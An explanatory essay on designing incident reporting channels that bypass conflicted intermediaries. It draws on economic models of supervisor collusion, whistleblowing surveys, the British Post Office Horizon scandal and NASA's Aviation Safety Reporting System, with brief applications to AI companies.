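# Designing incident reporting channels that bypass conflicted internal intermediaries

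## Why reports stop at people who share the institution's interests

An incident reporting channel is the route by which someone who sees or foresees harm in an institution's work reports it to someone able to act on it. The route often begins with the reporter's own manager. In a May 2024 Gallup survey of 21,543 US employees, half of those who had reported unethical behaviour had gone to their manager first, according to Kemp in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*.

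Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, nine days before a launch, that the new model gives working instructions for a dangerous poison to anyone who asks twice. Under the company's procedure, she must write up the fault and give it to the head of the product. A third of his pay for the year depends on launching this quarter, and a repair would take two months. He can keep the directors from ever learning that they had a decision to make, without threatening her or destroying anything. He can ask for another round of tests, or call the finding an edge case and put it on the list for the next version.

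### Intermediaries, receivers and routes

An intermediary is someone who must receive, assess or pass on a report before it reaches a person able to act. The head of the product is one, and he is conflicted because he stands to lose if others believe the report or act on it. The loss need not be financial. A department head may have approved the design that failed, and a company lawyer may have to defend the company against the person confiding in her. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes this conflict at OpenAI, whose whistleblower channels ran through the legal team that would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

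A bypass channel carries a report around a conflicted intermediary to a person or body able to act on it, called the receiver. On an internal route, the receiver is someone in the institution, who may be as senior as the board. On an external route, it is a regulator, law enforcement, a legislature or an independent outside body. Telling the press or the public directly is public disclosure. The law can treat external reporting and public disclosure very differently. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016 the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law. The shield does not cover disclosure to a newspaper.

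A bypass channel can be internal or external. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names a company's board and a designated government body as possible receivers. A direct line to independent directors may avoid every manager with a bonus at stake. An external channel to a regulator fails as a bypass if the regulator forwards each complaint to the company's compliance office. Some designs put several receivers in order. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, suggests that serious concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to government. This gives the company a chance to put things right, which is useful when the report is mistaken or the fault is easy to fix. But the first receiver may answer to the executives who want to launch,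 so the paper asks that individual evaluators keep the right to go to the authorities themselves.

Letting the manager choose where a report goes is weaker still. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), a study by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' employment appeals, advises managers with a stake in the outcome to refer a report to someone impartial, such as the agency's inspector general. That is sound advice, but it relies on conflicted managers to notice the conflict and act against their own interest.

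Reporters can also keep their names back, in two ways that people often confuse. The receiver of a confidential report knows who made it and keeps the name from others. Nobody, the receiver included, knows who made an anonymous report. Eighty percent of the federal employees in the Board's 2010 survey considered it important to be able to report without disclosing their identity. Inspectors general told the Board how hard that is in practice, since wrongdoers can often work out the source from who knew what. One suggested that an anonymous reporter list several possible witnesses and include his or her own name among them. Another advised against anonymity altogether for an employee who had already complained to management: if the inspector general openly names the reporter, managers cannot later deny that they knew whom they were punishing. (Some newer methods add random noise to answers,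 so that a person can plausibly deny having reported at all.)

Most research on the subject concerns staff. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the people in these cases worked for the organisation they reported; Erin Brockovich was one of the few who did not. People whom an institution harms from outside, such as its customers or the villagers beside its dam, know the injury but often not its cause. They have no job there to lose, and they usually want compensation or repair as well as a correction. A grievance mechanism lets them complain and seek a remedy, but it can fail for the same reason as a staff channel if the official who receives the complaint is the one who approved the project.

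### The price of silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole worked out when a supervisor will hide what he knows. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes his model, which has three parties: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent produces revenue of θ + *a*, where *a* is effort and θ is how favourable conditions are, either low or high. The agent sees θ before choosing how hard to work, but the principal sees only the total. In a good year, the agent can therefore work less, produce the same revenue as in a bad year, and benefit from the saved effort. The principal can prevent this only by paying the agent extra for a good year's full output, by at least the amount of that benefit. Economists call the extra payment a rent.

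For example, let θ be 20 in a bad year and 24 in a good one, and let effort cost the agent *a*²/20, all in thousands of dollars. Effort is worth its cost up to *a* = 10, where one more unit costs as much as it brings in. At that level, a bad year yields 20 + 10 = 30 and costs the agent 5 in effort, which the principal must cover. In a good year, the agent can reach the same 30 with an effort of 6, since 24 + 6 = 30, at a cost of 1.8. The agent's rent is therefore 3.2, the gain from pretending that a good year is bad.

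Now the supervisor comes in. Sometimes he obtains hard evidence of what θ was. If he hands over proof of a good year, the principal can demand full effort and pay no more than its cost, and the agent loses 3.2. So the agent will give anything up to 3.2 for the supervisor's silence, and a supervisor on a fixed salary has no financial reason to refuse. Write *g* for the most the agent can offer for silence and *r* for what the principal pays for the truth. The supervisor reports honestly when

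*r* ≥ *g*

With *r* at 2, the agent can outbid the principal, and the supervisor hides the evidence. Tirole's principal therefore raises *r* and also asks for less effort in bad years, which makes the supervisor's silence worth less to the agent. At an effort of 8 instead of 10, the agent gains only 2.4 by pretending that a good year was bad, so a reward of 2.4 is enough. The lower effort costs the principal 0.2 in every bad year. If the supervisor dislikes risk, the principal must also compensate him because his income now depends on whether evidence turns up.

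In Tirole's model, the supervisor withholds only some evidence. The supervisor willingly passes on proof of a bad year, because the agent would otherwise have trouble showing that low output was no one's fault. The principal can therefore receive only true reports and still have a false picture. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor whom the agent pays not to monitor at all. In the launch example, this would be the manager who never orders the test.

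The head of the product has a reason to suppress bad news even without a bribe, because reporting it could lose him his bonus. With that loss as *b*, the condition becomes *r* ≥ *g* + *b*. If the bonus is $60,000 and the goodwill of a team that also wants to launch is worth another $20,000 to him, the company would have to pay him at least $80,000 for one honest report. Tirole assumed that a supervisor can suppress evidence but cannot fabricate it. Safety findings are rarely solid enough for that to hold, so a reward that large would probably also attract some false reports.

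It may be cheaper to raise the odds of discovery. Suppose that the directors learn with probability *p* that the manager sat on the finding, and that he then loses *F*. He passes it on when

*r* + *pF* ≥ *g* + *b*

With no reward and *F* at $200,000, *p* has to reach 0.4. A bypass channel raises *p* because the tester can take her finding elsewhere, so it can make reporting through the ordinary route more honest even in a year when nobody uses the channel. In Kofman and Lawarrée's (1993) extension of Tirole's model, summarised by Mookherjee, outside auditors similarly check the reports of inside auditors who may be colluding with the workers. The argument fails where burying a report does serious harm to the institution but none to the manager, because *F* is then close to zero and no value of *p* will help.

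### Layers and second routes

Large institutions put several intermediaries between the person who sees the harm and the person who can stop it. Even if each of four intermediaries passes on 70% of the reports they receive, only 24% (0.7⁴) reach the person who can act on them.

The 0.7 is an invented figure, but Oliver Williamson used the same kind of multiplication in 1967, when he argued that a firm loses a fixed fraction of its control at each level of management and that this limits how large it can grow. He cited psychological experiments in which a message deteriorated as it passed from person to person, though each felt sure of having passed on everything important. Some loss can therefore occur without bad faith. Mookherjee notes, however, that Williamson assumed the loss and did not explain it. When Calvo and Wellisz (1978) modelled why supervisors make an effort, they found that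 a firm could keep adding layers without limit. But they assumed that supervisors report their findings honestly, which a conflicted intermediary does not do.

The obvious fix is to add a second route. If that route succeeds half the time, the probability that both routes fail is 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38, so 62% of reports now get through. The idea that duplicate parts can make an organisation more reliable than any one of them is an old one in public administration. Martin Landau developed it, and Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* starts from his work to analyse the loss of the space shuttle in 1986.

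The 62% figure assumes that the two routes fail independently, which they don't when the people on both share the same incentives. Suppose half of all reports threaten nobody, and the other half threaten something that everyone on both routes wants, such as the launch. The harmless reports arrive 48% of the time by the first route and always by the second, while the threatening ones never arrive by either. Averaged over all reports, the first route still succeeds 24% of the time and the second 50%, but together they now deliver 50% instead of 62%. The 12-point drop understates the harm, because every report that threatened the launch is lost. An institution that counted only how many reports reached the top would see its success rate roughly double after adding the second route.

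NASA's engineers had a second reporting route on the organisation chart, but the same budget and schedule pressures affected both routes. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission described a "silent safety" system at the agency, in which budget cuts had left the safety organisation short of people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, expected to find a vigorous safety organisation but described a safety culture straining to hold together the remnants of a once robust programme.

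### Fear and futility

Many people never report at all, mainly because they fear retaliation (any harm done to a person because that person reported or might report) or believe that nothing will be done. POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* calls these the dominant reasons for silence in every sector, and in general surveys the two are about equally common. In Gallup's survey, 22% of those who had not reported unethical behaviour thought that no action would follow and 20% feared retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), which covers 12,000 employees in 16 countries, reports 34% for both. It also found that neither figure had changed since 2021, even though more people were speaking up.

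Among US federal employees, futility seems to deter reporting more than fear does. In 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked more than 40,000 of them what would matter in deciding whether to report. Ninety percent chose the prospect that someone would correct the problem, and 62% chose protection from reprisal. From a longer list of worries, 54% chose the belief that nothing would be done, and 37% chose the fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The longer list somewhat exaggerates the gap because it divides fear among many items, such as promotion, appraisals and relations with colleagues, and a frightened respondent might tick any of them. The first question does not have this problem. Still, most respondents were answering a hypothetical question, and people find it easier to tell a survey that they doubt management than that they are afraid. Federal employees also have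 statutory protection that, as LawAI points out, no federal law gives private-sector workers by default, so the Board's ranking may not carry over to a company.

The evidence is thinner for AI companies. A campaign text, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, draws on interviews with current and former insiders who suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A rule against dismissal would probably not reassure that person.

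The risk of retaliation and the risk that a report never gets through need different repairs. In a simple model, a person reports when the chance that the report gets through, times the good it would do, exceeds the chance of retaliation times the harm it would cause. Of those who had raised concerns, 46% told the Institute of Business Ethics that they suffered retaliation or some other disadvantage, so we can use 46% as the chance of retaliation. If 24% of reports get through, the good must be more than 1.9 times the harm before speaking up makes sense. Halving the risk of retaliation lowers that threshold to about 0.96, while raising delivery to 62% without changing the risk lowers it to 0.74. The delivery rates are illustrative, so these figures don't establish which repair helps more. A channel that hides the reporter's name but leads to a powerless receiver addresses only the risk of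 retaliation. It may also make the report less likely to get through, since an investigator cannot put further questions to an anonymous reporter who leaves no way to reply.

Whistleblowers who persist tend to take their reports outside the organisation. Half of those Beri and Baker studied made their first report externally, and over 80% made their last one externally. The sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded, so it cannot show how many people reported internally once and gave up.

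### Five questions for any channel

Anyone who wants to judge a reporting channel, in AI or elsewhere, can ask the following.

1. Who receives the report? The answer has to name the first person who can delay, reword or drop it, who may not be the person named in the policy.
2. Who pays the receiver, and who can dismiss the receiver? An ombudsman whose contract comes up for renewal by the chief executive has a *b* of his own.
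3. Who learns the reporter's identity? This includes people who could infer it from the content of the report, or from the questions an investigator asks afterwards.
4. What can the receiver compel? Some receivers can demand documents, halt a launch or order a remedy, while others can only write a letter and hope for an answer.
5. How would anyone know that the channel works? A channel that receives few reports may belong to an institution where little goes wrong or to one where nobody trusts it. To tell which, someone has to take the harms that came to light in other ways and find out whether anybody had tried to report them first.

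## The British Post Office: complaints about a faulty computer system

Sub-postmasters in Britain began to report errors in Horizon, the Post Office's new accounting system, almost as soon as it reached their branches in about September 1999. Over the next twenty years they complained to a helpline, to investigators and to their own association, and some complaints reached Fujitsu, which supplied the software, but all four had something to lose if Horizon was faulty. The High Court ruled in the sub-postmasters' favour in December 2019.

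A sub-postmaster runs a Post Office branch under contract, often in a shop they own. The Post Office, a state-owned company with more than 11,000 branches, required every branch to use Horizon. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed more than the branch held, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference. Some of these shortfalls were real, caused by miscounting or theft, but others existed only in the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew this or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the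 fiction that its data was always accurate".

Williams thinks courts across the United Kingdom likely convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. They acquitted another 50 to 60. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Many more never went to court but paid for losses that had not happened. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

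Families attribute the suicides of 13 people, six of them former sub-postmasters, to Horizon. Williams had no medical evidence and did not find that Horizon caused the deaths, though he called a connection a real possibility. The NZ Herald headline *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* overstates his conclusion. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

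This account comes from the inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, which covers the harm and the compensation. Five more volumes will cover who knew what and when. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote on 8 July 2026 that they were still some months away, and he plans to publish them together. Until then, the case histories in the first volume remain the witnesses' own accounts. The Post Office did not challenge them at the hearings, and Williams has made no findings on the details.

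### The helpline

Martin Griffiths ran a branch in Ellesmere Port for years without trouble. Shortfalls began to appear in about 2009 and grew, and for about four years he asked the helpline for help without success. His family says the staff made him feel that he was the only one with the problem. Many sub-postmasters told the inquiry the same. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch in a village near Banbury, made 256 calls about transactions and balancing in the period before the audit that ended her career. She says she got no meaningful help.

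Helpline operators had no bonuses that depended on the accounting software, so their conflict of interest was weaker than a manager's. But they worked for organisations that treated every shortfall Horizon showed as a debt. An operator who agreed that the system might be wrong would have undermined the Post Office's demand for money from that caller and from everyone else.

Telling callers that they were alone did particular damage, because the evidence against Horizon lay in the pattern across branches. Suppose that carelessness or theft causes an unexplained shortfall in 2% of the 11,000 branches each year, and a software fault causes one in another 0.5%. (Both rates are invented.) That makes 220 shortfalls from carelessness or theft and 55 from the software. Someone who judges each case on its own will blame the sub-postmaster every time, since that is four times as likely to be right,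 and will wrong 55 people a year without any malice. Only someone who looks at all 275 together can notice that 55 of them followed the same sort of transaction. The helpline was well placed to find the fault because it received the calls from different branches.

Griffiths's sister tried to convince him that others were reporting the same thing, but by then he was too depressed to respond. The Post Office had suspended him without pay in 2011. In May 2013 robbers injured him at the branch, and a Post Office investigator advised that he should bear part of the loss. The Post Office gave him notice that July. He and his family had by then repaid very large sums, including about £62,000 from his parents, all their savings. He walked in front of a bus in September 2013 and died in hospital the next month, aged 59. The inquiry later heard that the Post Office had paid his widow compensation in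 instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement, the NZ Herald reports.

### Fujitsu's answer about its own system

Fujitsu, which backed the helpline, understood Horizon better than anyone and had the most to lose commercially from admitting that the system reported losses that had not occurred. The Post Office relied on Fujitsu anyway. Mrs Stubbs had spent 27 years at her branch, first as her husband's assistant and then, after his death, as sub-postmistress. When she disputed her shortfalls, her member of Parliament took up the case and, by her account, received a promise of a full investigation. Neither of them ever saw a result. According to the High Court's judgment in *Post Office Group Litigation*, Fujitsu had apparently only asserted that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", which the judge did not consider an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

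It is hard to avoid asking the builder of a system whether the system works, because nobody else knows enough about it. But the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for its records of known faults instead of its opinion. An engineer's log entry, written to help a colleague fix a bug, is harder to slant than a letter written to reassure a customer. Those records eventually came out and did much to decide the case.

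### Investigator, prosecutor and creditor

The Post Office owned the Horizon computer system, claimed the missing money, investigated the losses and, in England and Wales, brought its own prosecutions against sub-postmasters who denied responsibility. *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the first of two High Court rulings that year in the sub-postmasters' favour, records the Post Office's general position that sub-postmasters had caused any shortfall Horizon showed, through mistake or dishonesty. A sub-postmaster who disagreed had to prove otherwise without access to the data that might have helped.

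An accounting dispute usually became a criminal matter quickly. Auditors arrived, the Post Office suspended the sub-postmaster, and its investigators held an interview under caution. Many of those charged faced counts of both theft and false accounting. The false accounting charge was often for signing accounts that declared cash the branch did not have, which some people did because they could not explain the shortfall or afford to make it up. Defence barristers would advise that theft from a Post Office probably meant prison, but that pleading guilty to false accounting would probably avoid it.

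That was reasonable advice for each client, but a guilty plea meant that no court tested Horizon. Those who refused took a large risk. Janine Powell refused to plead guilty to something she had not done and was sentenced to 18 months. Harjinder Butoy, whose auditors had told him a week earlier that all was well, refused some kind of plea bargain and was sentenced to 39 months. The Post Office then obtained a confiscation order against him for £61,294. It had already seized £51,000, and his father paid the rest to spare him more time in prison.

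The Post Office learned little even from the acquittals. The inquiry believes that judges directed many of them, and any one might have prompted somebody to ask what was wrong with the evidence. But each acquittal concerned one branch, and the Post Office had no reason to consider them together.

In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public authorities rather than the Post Office prosecuted these cases. They had no Post Office debt to collect and no system to defend, but they too relied on Horizon data in most or all of the cases, and they continued for some years after the Post Office stopped prosecuting in autumn 2013. This suggests that the fault did not lie in letting a company prosecute. An independent receiver can still reach the conflicted party's conclusion if all of its information comes from that party.

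### A federation that could not fund a lawsuit

Sub-postmasters also had a representative body, the National Federation of SubPostmasters (NFSP), formerly a trade union. In its closing submission to the inquiry, the NFSP (2024) accepted that members who asked for help did not get the support they should have. It attributed this to the Post Office, which it says insisted for years to the government, the courts, the press and the federation that Horizon was "robust". That may well be true, but the federation, unlike the courts or the press, had members who were telling it the opposite.

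In July 2015 the federation became financially dependent on the company it was supposed to challenge. The Post Office agreed to pay it £1.5 million a year for 15 years, plus more than £1 million a year for specific projects, or about £37.5 million in total, according to Post & Parcel's *UK postmasters' federation favours 15-year Post Office Ltd funding deal*. The federation also had to make membership free, which ended its income from subscriptions. A critique among the papers of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, written from the perspective of the rival Communication Workers Union, had described the end of that income as inevitable. The federation's *b*, the amount it would lose by passing on bad news, was now most of its budget.

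Clause 5.2 of the Post Office and NFSP's *Grant Framework Agreement* (2015) let the federation represent individual sub-postmasters, lobby ministers and comment publicly on Post Office policy, even unfavourably. Clause 5.3 overrode clause 5.2. Under it, the federation could not run or encourage media or political campaigns against the Post Office, organise protests or petitions, fund litigation against it, or do anything else that might be "materially detrimental" to it. The federation also could not undertake any public activity that might prevent the Post Office from carrying out a policy.

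The Post Office had several ways to enforce this. It approved the federation's plan each year, and the parties met annually to check, among other things, that nobody had broken clause 5.3. The federation had to report its own breaches promptly, and any breach allowed the Post Office to withhold the grant or demand money back. The federation also promised not to become a trade union again or merge with one, so its members could not easily have regained their independence that way.

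The federation's leaders saw the danger, and in their notes on an earlier draft, NFSP's *Grant framework agreement meeting*, they called the draft unacceptable and complained that "POL [Post Office Limited] want too much control". Other unions warned publicly that the federation was risking its independence, but its members voted overwhelmingly for the deal.

Within a year or so of the grant, sub-postmasters were preparing to sue, and the grant's terms barred the federation from paying for the case. The grant cannot explain why the federation had failed its members in the years before 2015. Fraser examined the relationship in his judgment and concluded that the federation was not independent of the Post Office.

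The parties rewrote the agreement in response, but only after five and a half years. The Post Office and NFSP's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement in respect of the Grant Framework Agreement* (2024) removes the prohibitions in clause 5.3 and allows the grant to fund disputes with the Post Office. The federation still may not become a union, and it must still agree a plan with the Post Office each year before it receives any money. It therefore cannot use the grant to fund a lawsuit against the Post Office unless the Post Office has approved that year's plan.

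### Second Sight

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament led by James Arbuthnot, the Post Office appointed Second Sight, a small outside firm of forensic accountants, to examine the sub-postmasters' complaints. The MPs accepted the choice, and nobody has suggested that the accountants had any stake in Horizon.

In their interim report of July 2013, they said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. They also described defects that had affected branch accounts, and criticised how the Post Office supported and investigated its sub-postmasters. In public, the Post Office stressed the first finding.

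The weight of a "no evidence so far" finding depends on who chose what the reviewers could see. The Post Office itself had told Second Sight about the defects described in the interim report, which is to its credit but also shows that the reviewers relied on it for information. Suppose 3 of 100 files contain proof of a fault, and the reviewers read 40. If they pick the 40 at random, they have a 79% chance of finding at least one of the three, so they learn a good deal from finding nothing. They learn very little from it if the institution picks the files. Second Sight faced this problem with the prosecutions. In 2015 it told a committee of MPs that the Post Office was withholding full legal files that Second Sight had asked to see.

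The same year, the Post Office sacked Second Sight and closed the mediation scheme it had set up for the complaints. Around that time, its general counsel, Jane MacLeod, sent a threatening letter to a trade magazine investigating the affair, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

Second Sight's accountants may have been impartial, but that would have made little difference, because the Post Office paid them, decided which documents they got and could end the work when it became unwelcome. An outside reviewer on those terms can form independent opinions but still needs the institution's permission to do the work. Evaluators who work inside an AI company under its contract can be in the same position. The Post Office could have let a third party control the fee, agreed in advance which files the reviewers would get, and given up the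 power to dismiss them without the MPs' consent. It would have had little reason to accept any of these terms unless someone could force it to.

The review did, however, put on record that Horizon had defects, and the Post Office stopped prosecuting people on the basis of Horizon data within months of the interim report. The later volumes ought to settle whether the report caused this.

### The alliance, the press and Parliament

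The successful route for complaints began with sub-postmasters who had already lost their branches. Alan Bates, who had IT experience, asked for more training on Horizon, and the Post Office told him he was not entitled to any. It ended his contract while he was openly disputing the system's accuracy. In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and that year Bates and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance (JFSA).

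The alliance had two advantages over the federation. Most of its members had nothing left that the Post Office could threaten to take, so their *b* was close to zero. The alliance also compared members' cases, which the helpline had not done. A sub-postmaster who met six others with the same unexplained shortfall could stop wondering whether he had miscounted.

Neither the press nor Parliament could force disclosure. Computer Weekly could publish the sub-postmasters' accounts, but it had no access to Fujitsu's logs. MPs gave substantial support, and without them there would have been no Second Sight investigation, but an individual MP who writes to a company for a constituent has no power to demand an answer, as Mrs Stubbs's MP found out. Journalists and MPs kept attention on the complaint and helped the complainants find one another. By 2016 the alliance was ready to go to court, and about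 555 people eventually joined the claim.

### The High Court

In March 2017 the court gave the group permission to sue together. The Post Office then asked the court not to schedule a substantive trial yet, and to hold another procedural hearing a year later. Fraser called this "a 19th Century timetable" and set the first trial for November 2018. After telling the court that it was concerned about bad publicity, the Post Office also tried to have large parts of the lead claimants' witness statements struck out.

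The Post Office wrote in its opening argument that, if the claimants were broadly right, this would be "an existential threat" to its ability to run its business as it did. That threat largely explains why no one inside the company who received a complaint about Horizon was in a position to believe it.

The Post Office mainly argued that Horizon was robust, that it could therefore infer from a Horizon shortfall that the sub-postmaster was responsible, and that the 550 or so cases had no common theme. Fraser rejected the last argument in his first judgment, in March 2019. Treating the claims as unconnected would have defeated the purpose of hearing them together and put each sub-postmaster back where the helpline had left them. According to the JFSA's summary, the ruling on the contracts required the Post Office to tell every sub-postmaster of known errors at once and to investigate a discrepancy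 fully before asking for the money, whereas for some twenty years it had asked for the money first.

Six days after that judgment, during the second trial, which concerned the software itself, the Post Office applied to have the judge removed for bias, and he refused. In *Post Office v Bates & Ors* (2019), a Court of Appeal judge refused permission to appeal that decision and described the application as "without substance". Four years earlier, the Post Office had been able to remove Second Sight by ending its contract.

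The court could also compel disclosure. The Post Office had at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers recorded faults and workarounds. Once the claimants' expert had the log and the related support tickets, he could match particular bugs to particular branches. In an appendix to *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, delivered on 16 December 2019, Fraser (2019) listed the bugs he had found. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party should advance a realistic case and support it with careful evidence.

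Even this judgment had limits, because a court can judge only what the parties put before it. Fraser considered the version of Horizon in use since 2017 far more robust than the earlier ones, and Williams at first assumed the same. Williams has since heard evidence from Fujitsu and sub-postmasters suggesting that this assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

It took more than seventeen years to get the order that allowed the group to sue, and another two years and nine months to get the judgment on the software. Few complainants could have paid for the litigation. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money on the case, according to Computer Weekly. It settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal fees, leaving them with less than about £52,000 each on average. Griffiths's alleged shortfalls alone may have come to twice that. In April 2021 the Court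 of Appeal quashed the convictions of McDonald and Butoy, more than ten years after they went to prison.

The public inquiry that followed, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, had far greater powers than Second Sight. By its own figures, it disclosed 274,604 documents to the participants and heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. Yet MacLeod, who lives in Australia, declined to give oral evidence, and Williams had no adequate means of compelling her. The solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over this. In *We apologise unreservedly*, Railton (2025), the Post Office's chair, now accepts that the company "did not listen to postmasters".

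Nobody has yet faced a criminal charge for how the Post Office and Fujitsu handled the complaints. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. The officer in charge has 135 investigators and has said he would need 210 to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. Any punishment of an individual for burying a report about Horizon would come nearly thirty years after the first sub-postmasters rang the helpline.

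## Aviation: reports to NASA instead of the regulator

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, when it hit a mountainside in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

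When TWA's crew were 44 miles from the airport, a controller told them they were "cleared for the approach" without mentioning a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, although the ground ahead rose almost that high. He had seen a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart but decided that it did not apply to his route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, put the crew's decision first among the causes. But its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) also found that unclear procedures had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was keeping the aircraft clear of the ground.

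NASA later identified the earlier crew's airline, which the report does not name, as United. In January 1974 United had invited its pilots to report hazards anonymously and had promised not to punish anyone as a result. When the October report came in, United investigated it and contacted the Dulles tower. Its representative came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport and watch flights on radar when they had time. Several United pilots then read the approach chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It notified its crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own.

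This was a much better internal route than the Post Office's helpline. The airline believed the report and acted on it within weeks, but the arrangement included no way to warn pilots at other companies.

Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, recalls that United did tell the FAA that its crews found the wording confusing. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, she says the FAA did not know what to do with the information. The accident report, written within a year of the crash, is probably more reliable on what United did. According to the report, the US Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing cause. TWA therefore knew that the wording was ambiguous, but not that it had nearly caused a crash at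 Dulles that autumn.

### The programme that pilots refused to use

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA writes flight rules, issues and can suspend pilots' licences, and runs air traffic control. A pilot who reported a confusing clearance to the FAA might be confessing a violation to the agency that would punish it.

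The FAA tried to remove that fear with a waiver. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the circular that explained the new scheme, the agency promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident if someone reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The terms were generous, but the reports went to an FAA office in Washington. The agency would protect a reporter's name only on written request and only as far as the law allowed. The form had that request directly above the space for the reporter's name and signature.

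Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for it believed the agency had manipulated the data or left some out. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog that reprints the FAA's chronology. Connell says the programme received no reports in its first six months.

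By then the FAA had turned to NASA. Under an agreement of 15 August 1975, NASA would receive the reports, remove the names and analyse them. NASA had no power to punish pilots. It also had its own reason to want candid reports, because its Ames Research Center in California studied human error in flying, and *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes the new system as a source of data for that research. The aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA made minor changes. Two of these changes removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database, which protected companies as well as pilots but made the data less useful.

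The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, who managed it. The FAA had offered much the same waiver a year earlier and received no reports. The main difference was that reports now went to NASA instead of the FAA, though support from aviation organisations and stronger protection of reporters' names must also have helped.

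### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude, and her aircraft descends 700 feet too low before the captain notices. Nobody is hurt. That evening she fills in NASA's form, on paper or online. The form's identity strip contains her name and contact details.

NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, both with the reporter's name still attached. Her report describes neither. At least two analysts then read it for the hazard it reveals. Many of the program's analysts have long experience in aviation. If something is unclear, they can use the strip to phone her. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters, and they reached about 70% of those they tried.

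NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy. Her report is confidential until NASA returns the strip and anonymous afterwards, so analysts can question her before then. They have little time to do so. In the early years, NASA aimed to remove identifying details within 72 hours.

Analysts also delete anything else in the text that might identify the reporter or her colleagues. In the published version, they often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, states that the system has never breached confidentiality under NASA's management.

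If the hazard falls into one of seven categories that need immediate attention, NASA may send an alert to whoever can deal with it. Pilots once reported that mirrors at an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them in flight. NASA issued an alert, the state's energy commission also heard about the problem, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned. Other reports are used in research studies or a monthly newsletter. Only about 7% appear in the searchable public database.

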